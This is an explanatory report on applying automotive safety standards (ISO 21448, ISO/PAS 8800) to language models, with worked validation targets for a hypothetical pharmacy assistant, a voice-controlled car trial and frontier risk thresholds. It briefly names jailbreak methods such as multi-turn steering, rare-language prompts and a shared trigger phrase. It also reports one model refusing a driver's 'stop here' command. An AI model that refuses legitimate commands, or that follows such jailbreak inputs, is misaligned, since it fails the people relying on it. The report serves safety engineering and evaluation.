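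### Known and unknown scenarios

ISO 21448 divides all scenarios into four areas, according to whether engineers know about them and whether they are hazardous.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | A question about storing insulin, which the assistant answers well in tests | A question about two medicines with similar names, which it confuses in tests |
| Unknown | An unusual question that nobody has tried and that it would answer well | An unusual question that nobody has tried and that would produce a dangerous answer |

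SOTIF aims to shrink the known and unknown hazardous areas. *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (Henriksson, Berger and colleagues, 2022) explains that engineers move a hazard from unknown to known by discovering it, and from hazardous to safe by fixing it.

SOTIF work starts with a specification, which includes the operational design domain (ODD). Analysts then list the hazardous behaviours and set an acceptance criterion for each, unless people can generally control the outcome or nobody would be hurt. Next they look for insufficiencies and the conditions that trigger them. If the risk is too high, they change the system or restrict its use and start again. Otherwise they test the known hazardous scenarios and search for unknown ones, for example with long road trials. They judge the remaining risk before release and monitor the system in service.

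A fix can make a system less useful. Henriksson and colleagues tested programs that reject pictures unlike those an image-recognition network learned from. When set to catch 95% of unfamiliar photographs from one collection, the programs also rejected 46% to 72% of the ordinary pictures.

The unknown hazardous area never becomes empty, and nobody can list its contents, but engineers can put an upper limit on its size indirectly. If a system handles a long, representative run of ordinary use without any hazardous behaviour, the hazardous behaviours that remain possible must together be rare.

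### From an acceptance criterion to a validation target

In ISO 21448, an acceptance criterion represents "the absence of an unreasonable level of risk". A validation target is a "value to argue that the acceptance criterion is met". The pharmacy chain's criterion is at most one serious harm per million questions, and it stays the same whatever test the chain uses. The validation target specifies a method, an amount of evidence and a rule for passing, for example no dangerous answers to 30,000 real questions. The criterion can come from ALARP, a comparison such as GAMAB or another rule.

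*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) works through the standard's example of an emergency braking system that might brake for no reason and cause a rear-end collision. The criterion is that such braking should be no more frequent than the rear-end collisions that human drivers cause. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country's vehicles travel 700 billion kilometres a year and have 100,000 rear-end collisions. That is one collision every 7 million kilometres, so the system may brake without cause at most once in that distance. To show this at the usual level of confidence, the carmaker would have to drive about 21 million kilometres without one unintended braking.

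This is stricter than necessary, because many unintended brakings end without a collision. The standard therefore allows engineers to convert a tolerable rate of harm into a tolerable rate of hazardous behaviour:

tolerable rate of behaviour = tolerable rate of harm / (P(exposed) × P(not controlled) × P(severe))

Each probability is conditional on the steps before it. If one unintended braking in 100 leads to a collision, the test distance falls from 21 million kilometres to 210,000.

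The pharmacy chain used the same conversion when it divided its limit of 1e-6 by 0.01 to get a tolerable dangerous-answer rate of 1e-4. Without that step, the chain would have to count serious harms, which would take 3 million questions, or three years of business, and would make its customers the test subjects. Counting dangerous answers takes only a hundredth as many questions.

That reduction is only as reliable as the factor of 0.01. Putze and colleagues criticise the standard's example for treating such probabilities as known from field data, because the system itself can affect them. A car that uses motorways more often will meet more lorries, for instance. Similarly, a pharmacist might miss more mistakes if a new model writes more convincingly, so the chain would have to measure the miss rate again. Putze and colleagues also object that the formula covers only one way a harm can occur.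 If several kinds of hazardous behaviour can cause the same injury, engineers have to add up their risks.

### How many clean answers are enough

To calculate the size of the test, start by supposing that the assistant is only just at the limit, with a dangerous-answer rate of p. The probability that n independent answers are all safe is (1 − p)^n, which is very close to e^(−pn) when p is small. The chain wants an assistant this bad to pass at most 5% of the time:

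e^(−pn) ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ −ln(0.05) / p ≈ 3 / p.

With a pharmacist, p is 1e-4 and the chain needs about 30,000 questions, which customers would ask in 11 days at a million questions a year. Without one, p is 1e-5 and the chain needs about 300,000 questions, which would take just under four months. Judging the answers takes more effort than collecting the questions. At two minutes per answer, an expert would need 1,000 hours to judge 30,000 answers and 10,000 hours to judge 300,000.

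The 5% is how often the test would pass an assistant that is exactly at the limit. A pass does not mean that the assistant has a 95% chance of being acceptable, because that chance also depends on how good the assistant was likely to be before the test.

A test that allows no dangerous answers also fails many acceptable systems. The assistant in the running example gives 50 dangerous answers per million, half the limit that applies with a pharmacist. In 30,000 questions it would give 1.5 on average, so it would pass only 22% of the time. The chain can improve the assistant's chances by running a longer test that allows a few dangerous answers, with the number set so that an assistant at the limit is no more likely to pass than before.

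| Dangerous answers allowed | Questions needed | Chance that the running example passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 22% |
| 1 | 47,400 | 31% |
| 5 | 105,100 | 57% |
| 10 | 169,600 | 77% |

The chain has to choose a row before it starts testing. Suppose it plans for 30,000 questions, finds one dangerous answer and then decides to continue to 47,400. An assistant whose rate of dangerous answers is exactly at the limit now has two chances to pass, and its probability of passing rises from 5% to 7.6%. Betschinske and colleagues therefore rule out extending a failed test of this kind. Sequential tests allow for several looks at the data, but the tester has to plan them in advance.

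Repairing the system and testing it again creates a similar problem. The chain needs fresh questions each time, because a model corrected on the old ones may have learned little else. Even then, if the chain tested 14 versions that were all exactly at the limit, the chance that at least one would pass would be just over half.

Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ten ways to shorten road tests, including simulation and the use of earlier data. Each had gaps or other substantial weaknesses, and none could fully replace driving on real roads.

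### What the number assumes

The 3/p rule assumes that the answers are independent, an assumption that is easy to violate when testing a language model. Suppose the chain takes 300 real questions and has a model reword each one in 100 ways. This produces 30,000 questions, but if all the versions of a question succeed or fail together, the chain has only 300 independent observations. Even if the test found no dangerous answers, it would show only that the dangerous-answer rate is below about 1%, a limit 100 times higher than the chain needs.

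The questions also have to match what customers will ask, in the right proportions. Real customers misspell medicines, leave out their age and mention important facts last. Questions from a textbook may have none of these features. The chain can collect 300,000 real questions in four months by running the assistant with a pharmacist before it considers removing the pharmacist. A developer with no deployed product can't do this and has to guess the mix of questions.

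The test also depends on judges recognising dangerous answers. If they miss 10% of them, the chain needs about 33,000 clean answers instead of 30,000, and if they miss half, it needs 60,000. The chain can estimate how many they miss by including answers it already knows are dangerous. If judges also wrongly flag one safe answer in 10,000, they will flag about three in the test, and an assistant that gives no dangerous answers would fail 95% of the time. The chain therefore needs a second opinion on every flagged answer, preferably from someone who gains nothing if the assistant passes.

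Finally, the chain has to deploy the same assistant it tested, because a new model version, a rewritten system prompt or a different medicines database may change the rate. The difficulty is greater for agents. A companion report to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that their behaviour in use is hard to predict from pre-deployment testing alone.

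### When only the questions change

A result can also become wrong while the assistant stays exactly the same. Suppose another invented model gives a dangerous answer to one in 100,000 routine questions, but to one in 1,000 questions from people who take five or more medicines. Call the second kind complex. Its overall rate is an average of the two, weighted by how often each kind of question occurs:

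rate = (share routine × 1e-5) + (share complex × 1e-3)

| Share of complex questions | Overall rate | Dangerous answers per million |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.0e-5 | 20 |
| 9.1% | 1.0e-4 | 100 |
| 10% | 1.1e-4 | 109 |

When 1% of questions are complex, the model is well within the limit that applies with a pharmacist, and it has a 55% chance of giving 30,000 answers without a dangerous one. If the chain then offers the assistant to care homes and the share of complex questions rises to 10%, the model exceeds the limit, although nobody has altered it. The original test could hardly have revealed this, because only about 300 of its 30,000 questions were complex, and the model would probably have answered all of them safely.

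A product can also change its own mix of users. If the assistant becomes known for explaining complicated prescriptions, more people with complicated prescriptions will use it.

SOTIF engineers deal with this by setting a separate validation target for each class of scenario, as *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) describes. The chain could allow for up to 10% of questions being complex and split the limit equally between complex and routine questions. Complex questions may then have a dangerous-answer rate of at most 5e-4, and routine ones about 5.6e-5. Betschinske and colleagues note that the error probabilities of two such tests add up, so the chain allows 2.5% for each test. It then needs to test about 7,400 complex questions and 66,400 routine ones without getting a dangerous answer.

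This is more than twice the size of the single test. But the result holds for any complex share up to 10%, and the invented model would almost certainly fail, since it would give about seven dangerous answers to the complex questions. The chain can also spot a change early by counting how many customers ask about five or more medicines, which is much quicker than waiting for enough dangerous answers to reveal it.

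The method protects only against changes in the mix of categories that someone thought to separate. Within that limit, a developer could help every deployer by publishing a rate for each kind of question, which each deployer could then weight by its own mix. A single average over the developer's test set would not apply to a deployer with a different mix.

### SOTIF terms for a language model

The two kinds of insufficiency are fairly easy to tell apart in a finished product. Suppose the assistant's specification lists 400 medicines but has no rule for herbal remedies. A customer asks about a listed medicine and says they take St John's wort, which interacts with many drugs, but the assistant answers without mentioning the interaction. This is an insufficiency of specification, because the integrator forgot to specify what the assistant should do. If the specification requires a warning and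 the model omits it, this is a performance insufficiency. The integrator can correct the specification by adding a rule, but a performance insufficiency may require a better model or another safeguard.

The distinction is much less useful for a general-purpose model on its own. Putze and colleagues point out that "intended functionality" in ISO 21448 means specified functionality. A developer may describe how a model should behave in general, but it has no complete description of correct answers about medicines, law, chemistry and every other subject, so almost any harmful answer could count as a gap in the specification. Koopman and Widen note that the standard presumes engineers can write a sufficiently complete specification before deployment, which is already difficult for public roads.

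ISO 21448 lets a supplier develop a component before knowing the exact system around it. Conrad and Schildbach use this option for software that plans a car's path, but they still assume it will serve three known driving functions, on German motorways, in a finite list of vehicle types. The supplier of a general-purpose model usually has no such list.

Triggering conditions are easier to transfer. The off-topic tests described above revealed two of them, disguised phrasing and an earlier breach in the same conversation. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review of the evidence, lists related ways people have deliberately exploited models' weaknesses, including leading a model towards a forbidden answer over many turns and asking in a language that is rare in its training data, such as Swahili. By early 2025, leading systems resisted most of the listed methods, but people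 kept finding new ones.

Long documents and tool output also belong on the chain's list. The model may handle a long leaflet badly and miss a drug warning on page 40. The medicines database may return the entry for a drug with a similar name, and the model may repeat it accurately, so the answer would be wrong even though both had worked as built.

Engineers can search for such conditions automatically. Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026), in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, used a language model to invent difficult scenarios for autonomous systems such as robots. A second model assessed whether the scenarios were realistic, and a simulator ran them. The program then varied the revealing scenarios or generated new ones. The pharmacy chain could generate difficult questions in the same way, with pharmacists in place of the simulator. It could not add these questions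 to its 30,000, however, because difficult questions would then be far more common in the test than among the questions customers ask.

### A trial in a voice-controlled car

*I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (Feakins, Habli and colleagues, 2026) applies SOTIF to language models that control a car. It uses Talk2Drive, an open-source program that transcribes a driver's speech, has a language model interpret it and turns the result into a vehicle command. The paper examines delayed steering as the hazardous event. It uses ISO 21448 to analyse delays in the model's response, and ISO/PAS 8800, a newer document on AI in road vehicles, to analyse behaviour that conflicts with what people intend.

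The team tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Claude Opus 4.5 with 30 spoken commands, ten each for motorways, junctions and parking. Some models replied in under a tenth of a second, but some that do better on other tasks took many seconds, which is too slow for steering. One model refused an instruction to stop, which was a hazard in a car, though refusing might be a sensible precaution in a chatbot. Feakins and colleagues conclude that the remedies in both documents are incomplete for language models in this role.

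They present the trial as evidence that such failures exist, without estimating how often they occur. That caution is justified, because under the 3/p rule even a perfect result on all 30 commands would only have shown, at 95% confidence, that the model fails on fewer than about one command in ten. Newer models may well be faster and refuse less often, but a carmaker would still need a far larger test to show that one was safe.

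The *International AI Safety Report* recommended the approach more broadly. It called SOTIF "particularly relevant to general-purpose AI", because a system may operate correctly and still be dangerous in unforeseen circumstances. It also warned that the breadth of uses makes it hard to assure safety across all of them. That breadth is the main obstacle to setting a validation target for a whole model, since the target needs a representative sample of use.

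A developer also needs a number to test against. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that frontier developers' safety frameworks typically contain no explicit quantitative risk thresholds, unlike those in aviation and nuclear power. Without a tolerable rate p, a developer cannot calculate 3/p, so it cannot show that a million clean answers is enough.

### Deliberate misuse

*Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026) notes that ISO 21448 also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, which can itself be a triggering condition. Asking the assistant about a neighbour's tablets is a predictable misuse, and the chain can use its records to estimate how often customers do this.

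Attackers can choose the triggering condition. Suppose an odd phrase makes a model give forbidden instructions, and it occurs by chance in one of every ten million ordinary messages. A test of 300,000 messages has a 3% chance of including it. In ordinary use, missing it would matter little, because the phrase would hardly ever do harm. But once someone discovers it and posts it online, thousands of people can paste it into every message. Its frequency in the test then doesn't predict its frequency in use, and the failures are no longer independent.

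Testers can look for attacks directly, but the *International AI Safety Report* considers a thorough search intractable because a general-purpose model accepts too many possible inputs. If they find none, this shows only that those testers did not succeed with the methods and time they had, so it does not give a failure rate.

SOTIF's cycle of discovery and repair is still useful against attackers. A developer can treat each discovered attack as a known hazardous scenario, correct the system, check the correction and watch for variations. The report describes one study in which a defence, given one example of a kind of attack, stopped over 95% of attacks of that kind. To benefit, the developer must notice the first attack, still control the model and accept whatever harm that attack does. That harm may be tolerable if the result is a rude answer or a single wrong dose, but hardly if it is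 instructions that help someone make a biological weapon.

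## Deriving requirements for the AI component with ISO/PAS 8800

A validation target applies to a whole system, such as a car that has to stop at stop signs. The engineers who train the car's image-recognition model need a narrower target they can measure, such as the share of video frames in which the model finds the sign. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), describes how to derive one.

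The derivation starts from a safety requirement that other engineers have already set for the vehicle. ISO/PAS 8800 helps the AI component's engineers divide that requirement into smaller ones, but it does not help them decide how much risk to accept. A pharmacy chain that has set a limit on harm can use the same method for its assistant, but the developer of a general-purpose model usually has no such limit to start from.

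### What the specification covers

ISO/PAS 8800 applies to safety-related systems that use AI in series-production road vehicles, except mopeds. ISO published it in December 2024 as a publicly available specification, which requires less agreement than a full international standard. It focuses on machine learning in general and does not detail particular methods such as deep neural networks.

ISO/PAS 8800 extends ISO 26262 to cover malfunctions of an AI system, and extends ISO 21448, the SOTIF standard, to cover harm from an AI system that works as built. It also applies to some systems that ISO 21448 leaves out, such as an engine controller that uses AI to improve performance, because ISO 21448 is about functions that depend on awareness of the car's surroundings.

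The introduction states, "Hazard analysis and risk analysis are beyond the scope of this document." Carmakers do both for the whole vehicle under the older standards. ISO also considers it impossible to list detailed requirements that would make the remaining risk acceptably low, because uses of AI vary so much and the technology changes so quickly. Each project therefore has to argue for itself that its system is safe enough.

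Every step takes something from the vehicle level as given.

| Step | Taken as given | Worked out for the AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Allocated safety requirements | How often the vehicle function may fail | The AI system's share of those failures |
| Input space | The operational design domain (ODD) and the sensors | The range of inputs the model may receive |
| Safety properties | Which failures are hazardous | How robust and reliable the model has to be |
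| Metrics and thresholds | The tolerable failure rate, top speed and braking distance | A minimum score on a test |
| Data | The roads and the camera | Which images the team needs, and how many |
| Assurance argument | The claim that the argument has to support | The evidence and the reasoning that connects it to the claim |
| Monitoring in use | The level of risk that calls for action | What to record and when to retrain |

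### From missed stop signs to a test score

*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) applies these steps to a self-driving car that detects road signs with a camera and a learned model. BSI, the British standards body, published the example.

An analysis of the whole vehicle sets how many stop signs the car may miss per 1,000 miles. Hawkins takes this number as given without stating it. Dividing it by the number of stop signs the car will meet in 1,000 miles gives the tolerable chance of missing any one sign. The camera films each sign many times as the car approaches, so the model can miss it in some frames without harm. The system's architect decides how many detections the car needs, and the car's speed and worst-case braking determine how early it needs them. The resulting requirement is that the model correctly detect stop signs in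 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 metres.

A model can meet a per-frame requirement and still miss whole signs. Suppose the car passes 100 stop signs in 1,000 miles and films each for equally long. The model could detect signs in 95% of frames by losing each one for a moment, which would hardly affect the car. It could also reach 95% by detecting 95 signs in every frame and never detecting the other five, perhaps because branches partly cover them. The vehicle-level limit is on missed signs, so the team also has to count how many signs the model misses entirely.

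False detections matter too, because a car that stops for no reason may cause a rear-end collision. Hawkins requires that, of the frames that contain no sign, the model correctly reports none in more than 99%. At ten frames a second, the model could still make almost one false detection every ten seconds, so the car must not brake because of a single frame. A third requirement is that the model place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

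To suit the people training the model, Hawkins then combines all three requirements into one, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This widely used score runs from 0 to 1 and reflects missed objects, false detections and errors of position. The team has to justify that 0.90 satisfies the three original requirements, but the example does not include this justification. The step needs care because fewer false detections can offset missed signs in the combined score, and the two errors are not equally dangerous.

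### Data that cover the conditions

The model must keep its score in different levels of rain, fog, glare and daylight, and on signs that are partly hidden or damaged. Hawkins lists three or four levels for each of these six conditions and requires data for every viable combination. There could be as many as

4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations.

The example has about 52,000 images of 43 types of sign. Just one image of each type in every combination of conditions would require more than 74,000 images. Restricting the requirement to viable combinations reduces that number, but even a fairly simple task needs a great deal of data when the requirement covers combinations of conditions.

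The images also come from German roads, but the car is meant for British ones. The team removes signs that Britain does not use, merges some rare wildlife warnings into one class and generates artificial images of heavy rain. People who did not develop the model then assemble the final test, adding extra images of conditions that human drivers find difficult. In the example, the chosen model's score holds steady as artificial haze increases to the middle of the scale.

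If the model cannot meet its requirements in thicker fog, the AI team must report this to the engineers responsible for the vehicle. They might restrict the car to lighter fog or add another safeguard. ISO/PAS 8800 requires such reports whenever an AI system meets its requirements only in part, or only for some inputs. The AI team may not relax the requirement by itself, because it did not decide how many missed signs are tolerable.

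### Checking thresholds against each other

*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* derives requirements for a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. The car might mistake a similar road beside the motorway for the motorway and offer the feature there. This hazard rates only QM under ISO 26262, partly because the driver remains responsible. It still needs a SOTIF assessment because the injuries could be severe and the driver might not react in time.

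The derivation starts from a given requirement that the car use several kinds of sensor to stay inside its ODD. It then applies three safety properties to the software that determines whether the car is inside the ODD.

- Robustness: accuracy may fall by less than 1% when the satellite position is wrong by up to five metres, the camera image is noisy or the weather is moderately bad.
- Reliability: at least 99% of decisions must be correct, with no more than one false decision in ten hours.
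- Fairness: accuracy may differ by at most 2% between cities, suburbs and the countryside, or between wet and dry roads.

An analysis of what could go wrong leads to an additional requirement for a fallback. The software must calculate its confidence at least five times a second, and if this drops below 0.80, the car must start alerting the driver and slowing down within a tenth of a second.

These numbers are only a proof of concept, and the two reliability limits differ in strictness. If every confidence calculation counts as a decision, the software makes 180,000 decisions in ten hours. Over that period, the 99% accuracy limit would allow 1,800 errors, while the other limit allows one. The 99% limit is therefore redundant unless a "false decision" means something that lasts longer than a momentary error.

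The car also has to meet a vehicle-level target, for which the paper uses one undesired event per million kilometres as an example. At 100 km/h, one false decision in ten hours is one per 1,000 kilometres, so at most one false decision in 1,000 may lead to an undesired event. The driver and the other safeguards have to achieve that reduction, and someone has to show that they do. If tests show too much risk, the engineers keep the target but tighten the requirements, for example by raising the confidence threshold from 0.80 to 0.85, and test again.

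The requirements, the data and the test results go into the assurance argument, which is in effect a safety case for the AI system. ISO/PAS 8800 calls for this argument to be re-evaluated periodically during use, with data from cars on the road, and for a modified AI system to be approved again before it returns to service.

### Language models that control a car

Road-sign detectors have one task, and the carmaker can choose their training data. In June 2026, Feakins and colleagues examined a harder case in their trial of the voice-control program Talk2Drive. Its language model receives a transcript from the speech-recognition model Whisper and selects a script that operates the vehicle.

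The study attributes delayed steering to both slow responses and poor value alignment. ISO/PAS 8800 defines value alignment as behaviour "aligned with human values and with the expected human intent of the system". Feakins and colleagues looked for an equivalent to each method the specification suggests.

| Method in ISO/PAS 8800 | Type | Equivalent for a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial testing | Qualitative | Tests of the model for harmful abilities, or of the car for failures in use |
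| Ethical framework | Qualitative | A structured argument that the system is ethically acceptable |
| Value specification | Qualitative | Instructions in the system prompt, so far untested in safety-critical uses |
| Reward modelling | Quantitative | Further training on feedback from people or another model, which is expensive and mostly up to the developer |
| Robustness testing | Quantitative | Tests of the model on a well-defined task |

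The table contains no pass mark, so even a carmaker that used all five methods would have to work out from the vehicle how often the model may misunderstand a command.

In the trial of 30 spoken commands, GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest of the four models, refused to stop when told "Stop here please". Whisper once returned an empty transcript when a driver said "Slow down and move to the right lane", and Claude Opus 4.5 responded with a change to the left lane. Ordinary software could have caught the empty transcript before it reached the model.

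The models chose the same script as a simple keyword rule for 57% to 70% of commands. Feakins and colleagues rightly do not treat this agreement as accuracy. The rule maps "Please speed up" to a change to the left lane, so a model that chose a different script might have matched the driver's intent better.

### How long the car waits

The delays run from speech to command. The last column shows how far a car would travel at 100 km/h during the longest one.

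| Model | Mean delay | Longest delay | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8 s | 4.6 s | 128 m |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.1 s | 4.5 s | 126 m |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.7 s | 5.2 s | 145 m |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 17.5 s for the model alone | 105.1 s | 2.9 km |

Feakins and colleagues put most weight on the longest delays, because a car that usually responds quickly can still crash when one response is late. They gave up on testing a fifth model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, because it was too slow. They conclude that models that reason step by step before answering are entirely unsuitable for cars.

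That conclusion is too broad. Newer or smaller models may reason much faster, and Feakins and colleagues themselves suggest using their argument to assess such models later. But a faster language model would not solve the whole problem. Whisper alone took 1.2 to 1.6 seconds on average, so the car would travel at least 33 metres before the language model received the words.

A delay also cannot fail a safety test until someone sets a limit for it, and the limit depends on the command. A five-second delay is harmless when a driver asks for a parking space near the exit, but far too long when the command is to swerve. Engineers would have to derive a limit for each kind of command from speeds, distances and the driver's ability to take over. ISO/PAS 8800 leaves this analysis to the vehicle level.

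### What the carmaker cannot do with a bought-in model

Feakins and colleagues divide assurance into an upstream part, which concerns the general-purpose model, and a downstream part, which concerns that model in a particular vehicle. A carmaker has to deal with both, although it does not control the model's data or training and can change very little upstream.

This division breaks the sequence in ISO/PAS 8800 at the data step. The team in the road-sign example could delete German signs from its training data and add heavy rain. A carmaker that buys access to a language model cannot check the model's training data against requirements for steering, because the developer gathered that data from the web for every purpose. The carmaker can still compare models, test them in the car, write a system prompt and monitor the result. It can also fine-tune the model if the developer allows it, but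 Feakins and colleagues point to research from 2023 in which training on apparently harmless data had unintended effects.

They also find that ISO/PAS 8800 has only a few short sections on value alignment, and that it remains unclear how a monitor would recognise a misaligned command while the car is moving. Existing standards do not specify what engineers should do if a model fails to keep a consistent picture of the road from one moment to the next. Nobody has settled whether a hallucination, a confident but false answer, is an alignment problem or a technical one. The answer may matter less than it seems, because a carmaker can set a limit on wrong commands without classifying hallucinations as either.

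### Refining the pharmacy's limit

With a pharmacist involved, the hypothetical medication assistant is allowed up to 100 dangerous answers per million questions. Its developer could divide this allowance among three kinds of failure.

| Failure | Questions a year | Dangerous answers allowed | Tolerable rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer omits a warning about a serious interaction | 50,000 | 50 | 1 in 1,000 |
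| Another error in answering a permitted question | 930,000 | 30 | 1 in 31,000 |
| The assistant answers a question from outside the ODD | 20,000 | 20 | 1 in 1,000 |

The first row requires the answer to mention a serious interaction at least 99.9% of the time when the question involves one. By the 3/p rule, the engineers can show this with about 3,000 such questions and no omissions, instead of the 30,000 needed for the whole assistant.

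The second row, however, needs about 93,000 clean answers. Dividing the limit therefore increases the total testing, as it did when complex and routine questions were tested separately. The advantage of dividing it is that the engineers learn which part to repair and can use a different kind of evidence for each part.

This is useful for checking interactions between medicines. The 400 listed medicines form 79,800 pairs, so 3,000 test questions would cover only a small fraction of them. But the medicines database records which pairs interact. A short program could look up every pair a customer mentions and add the warning, and engineers could test the lookup on all 79,800 pairs. The model would then only have to recognise the names of the medicines. It could still make errors in doing so, but they would be much easier to measure.

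If the chain removes the pharmacist, every allowance falls tenfold, and the assistant may omit only one interaction warning in 10,000. The refinement does not establish whether there will be a pharmacist, or that 50,000 questions a year will concern interactions, so a developer that published its model's omission rate still could not tell a pharmacy whether the rate was low enough.

Joyce, Ghahremani and colleagues (2025) argued in *Why ISO/PAS 8800 is pivotal across all technology sectors including aerospace*, presented at a European Space Agency conference, that most of the specification's technical content is useful in other industries. They are right about its method for refining requirements. Aerospace companies also have their own hazard analyses to supply the first requirement.

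Medicine has such analyses too, but less guidance on language models. ISO's *Medical devices* (2026) explains how to apply the usual medical device risk management process to machine learning, but excludes devices that use large language models or generative AI. A pharmacy chain therefore could not rely on that guidance even if the law treated its assistant as a medical device.

### Guidance for every industry

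ISO and IEC also have a report that is not specific to any industry, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), or TR 5469. It covers using AI inside a safety function, using conventional safety functions to protect people from equipment that AI controls, and using AI to help design safety functions.

For the pharmacy, the program that looks up drug interactions would be a conventional safeguard around an AI system, while a classifier that recognises signs of an overdose would be AI inside the safety function. The chain needs much more evidence for the classifier, because its errors would directly remove protection.

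TR 5469 also sorts AI systems by the nature of their task and by how well existing standards can demonstrate their safety. In ISO's example, AI for which ISO 26262 is sufficient belongs to Class I. If Khlaaf's argument about trained models is right, a large language model is unlikely to qualify for that class. ISO/PAS 8800 adapts several ideas from TR 5469 to vehicles but does not use its classes.

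A technical report describes methods without requiring anyone to use them. ISO and IEC are therefore working on a series of specifications, TS 22440, with one part each for requirements, guidance and examples. BSI says the series is needed because existing cross-industry safety standards do not fully cover AI, which makes AI hard for companies to adopt.

The work has been slow. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 1*, which will contain the requirements, became a registered project in May 2024. The comment period for a committee draft of Part 3, which contains examples, closed in April 2026. ELISA's *AI-based Tooling* (2026), a set of slides from a June workshop on software for safety-critical systems, still listed TS 22440 as a draft. In a talk abstract, the safety company exida says the process is taking longer than the working group first expected,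 and asks whether the proposed methods suit the task or whether crucial ones are missing.

In *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI*, Kindermann (2025), who takes part in this work and manages functional safety at a maker of industrial sensors, reports that some people want only light rules for safeguards that reduce risk by less than SIL 1 requires. He favours holding even these safeguards to managed requirements, controlled versions and solid proof that the concept works. The pharmacist in the running example reduces risk tenfold, which is at the edge of SIL 1, so the outcome of this dispute would affect how strictly to treat an AI checker that replaced the pharmacist. Light rules would be a mistake for that checker, because the tolerable dangerous-answer rate depends on the tenfold reduction.

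TS 22440 will not supply the missing criterion either. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the German project entry for the first part of TS 22440, describes that part as a document for use with the applicable functional safety standards. Under IEC 61508, for example, engineers would still derive the required risk reduction from a tolerable frequency of harm, then use TS 22440 for the AI component of the safeguard.

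### The revision of ISO/PAS 8800

ISO is already replacing the 2024 specification. It marked that document for revision in February 2026 and first proposed two new publicly available specifications. In March it switched to full international standards, and it registered the first two as projects on 7 October.

ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* will define terms and concepts, and *Part 2* will contain the AI safety lifecycle and general requirements that do not depend on the type of AI or its application. Later parts can refine these requirements for particular methods, such as machine learning, and add new methods as they appear. DIN's *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases*, a separate project that began in June, will produce a technical report on how to apply ISO/PAS 8800.

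The new structure leaves room for a part on language models, which could fill some of the gaps that Feakins and colleagues found. Other industries should also find it easier to borrow general requirements that suit any type of AI. But "application" still means an application in a car. Both parts still apply only to series-production road vehicles and deal with unsafe behaviour "at the vehicle level", where someone has already decided what the vehicle is for.

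## Setting limits on the model itself

A developer can set some limits on a general-purpose model that has no defined use by starting from possible harms. The developer first picks a few harms so severe that they would matter wherever people used the model, such as an attack with a biological weapon. It then works out what capabilities a model would need to make such a harm more likely. It either keeps its model below that level of capability or adds safeguards once the model reaches it.

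The leading AI companies set limits for their most capable models this way. They don't need to know every use, but they need to know things like how many people attempt attacks and why most of them fail. Most companies publish a limit on what a model can do but not the probability of harm they consider acceptable.

### Compute, capability and risk

A compute threshold is a limit on the amount of calculation used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm to society, if its training took more than 10^25 operations. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, applies to models trained with more than 10^26. A developer can estimate the amount before training begins, but it is a very rough guide to danger, so Koessler and colleagues recommend using it only to choose which models to examine more closely.

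Even for that purpose, a compute threshold goes out of date quickly. The experts who led the drafting of the *Safety & Security Chapter* of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI assumed that about 5 to 15 companies would have systemic-risk obligations. They warned that hundreds of models might pass the compute threshold within a few years.

A capability threshold is a limit on what a model can do, such as giving a novice meaningful help with a known biological weapon. Developers can test for this before release. But the danger also depends on how many people want to carry out such an attack, how skilled they are and how well society has prepared.

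A risk threshold limits the probability and severity of the harm itself, which is what people care about. But nobody can reliably estimate catastrophic risks from AI, because there are few past incidents to learn from and the relevant knowledge is divided between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which hold the intelligence about attackers.

Koessler and colleagues propose that a company first choose a risk threshold, then use it to set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to release a model. A risk threshold can use the same unit of harm for different dangers, so the company would not accidentally tolerate ten times as many deaths from cyberattacks as from biological weapons.

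The proposal corrects a weakness that Koessler and colleagues saw in company practice in 2024. Companies mostly asked whether a capability could lead to a catastrophe, without asking how likely that was. A threshold set this way may be too strict, because attackers may not get access to the model or other defences may stop them.

### From a limit on attacks to a test score

Here is how the derivation might work, with invented numbers throughout. Ten groups a year attempt a serious attack of a certain kind, and all of them would use the model. The risk threshold is 0.01 additional successful attacks a year, or one a century. The model may therefore raise each group's chance of success by at most

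0.01 / 10 = 0.001, or 0.1 percentage points.

The developer can't measure this directly, because it can't stage attacks. It needs a risk model, which traces the path from a capability to the harm. Suppose one difficult technical step defeats most groups. Without the model, 2% of groups get past it, and 10% of those complete everything else. Each attempt then has a 0.2% chance of success, so an attack succeeds about once in 50 years. If the model helps only with the difficult step, it may raise the share of groups that get past it by

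0.1 / 0.1 = 1 percentage point, from 2% to 3%.

The developer could run a trial in which volunteers attempt a harmless task of similar difficulty, some with the model and some without. But it would need about 3,800 people in each group to have a good chance of telling a 2% success rate from a 3% one, so it uses an exam about the difficult step instead. It gives the exam to several older models and asks experts, who also have results from small trials, how much each model would help an attacker. The experts conclude that a model scoring 40% or less gives no real help, and that every ten points above 40% raise the share of groups that succeed at the step by half a percentage point. The limit of one percentage point then corresponds to a score of 60%.

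| Quantity | Invented value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 10 a year | Intelligence about attackers |
| Additional successes allowed | 0.01 a year | A decision about how much harm to tolerate |
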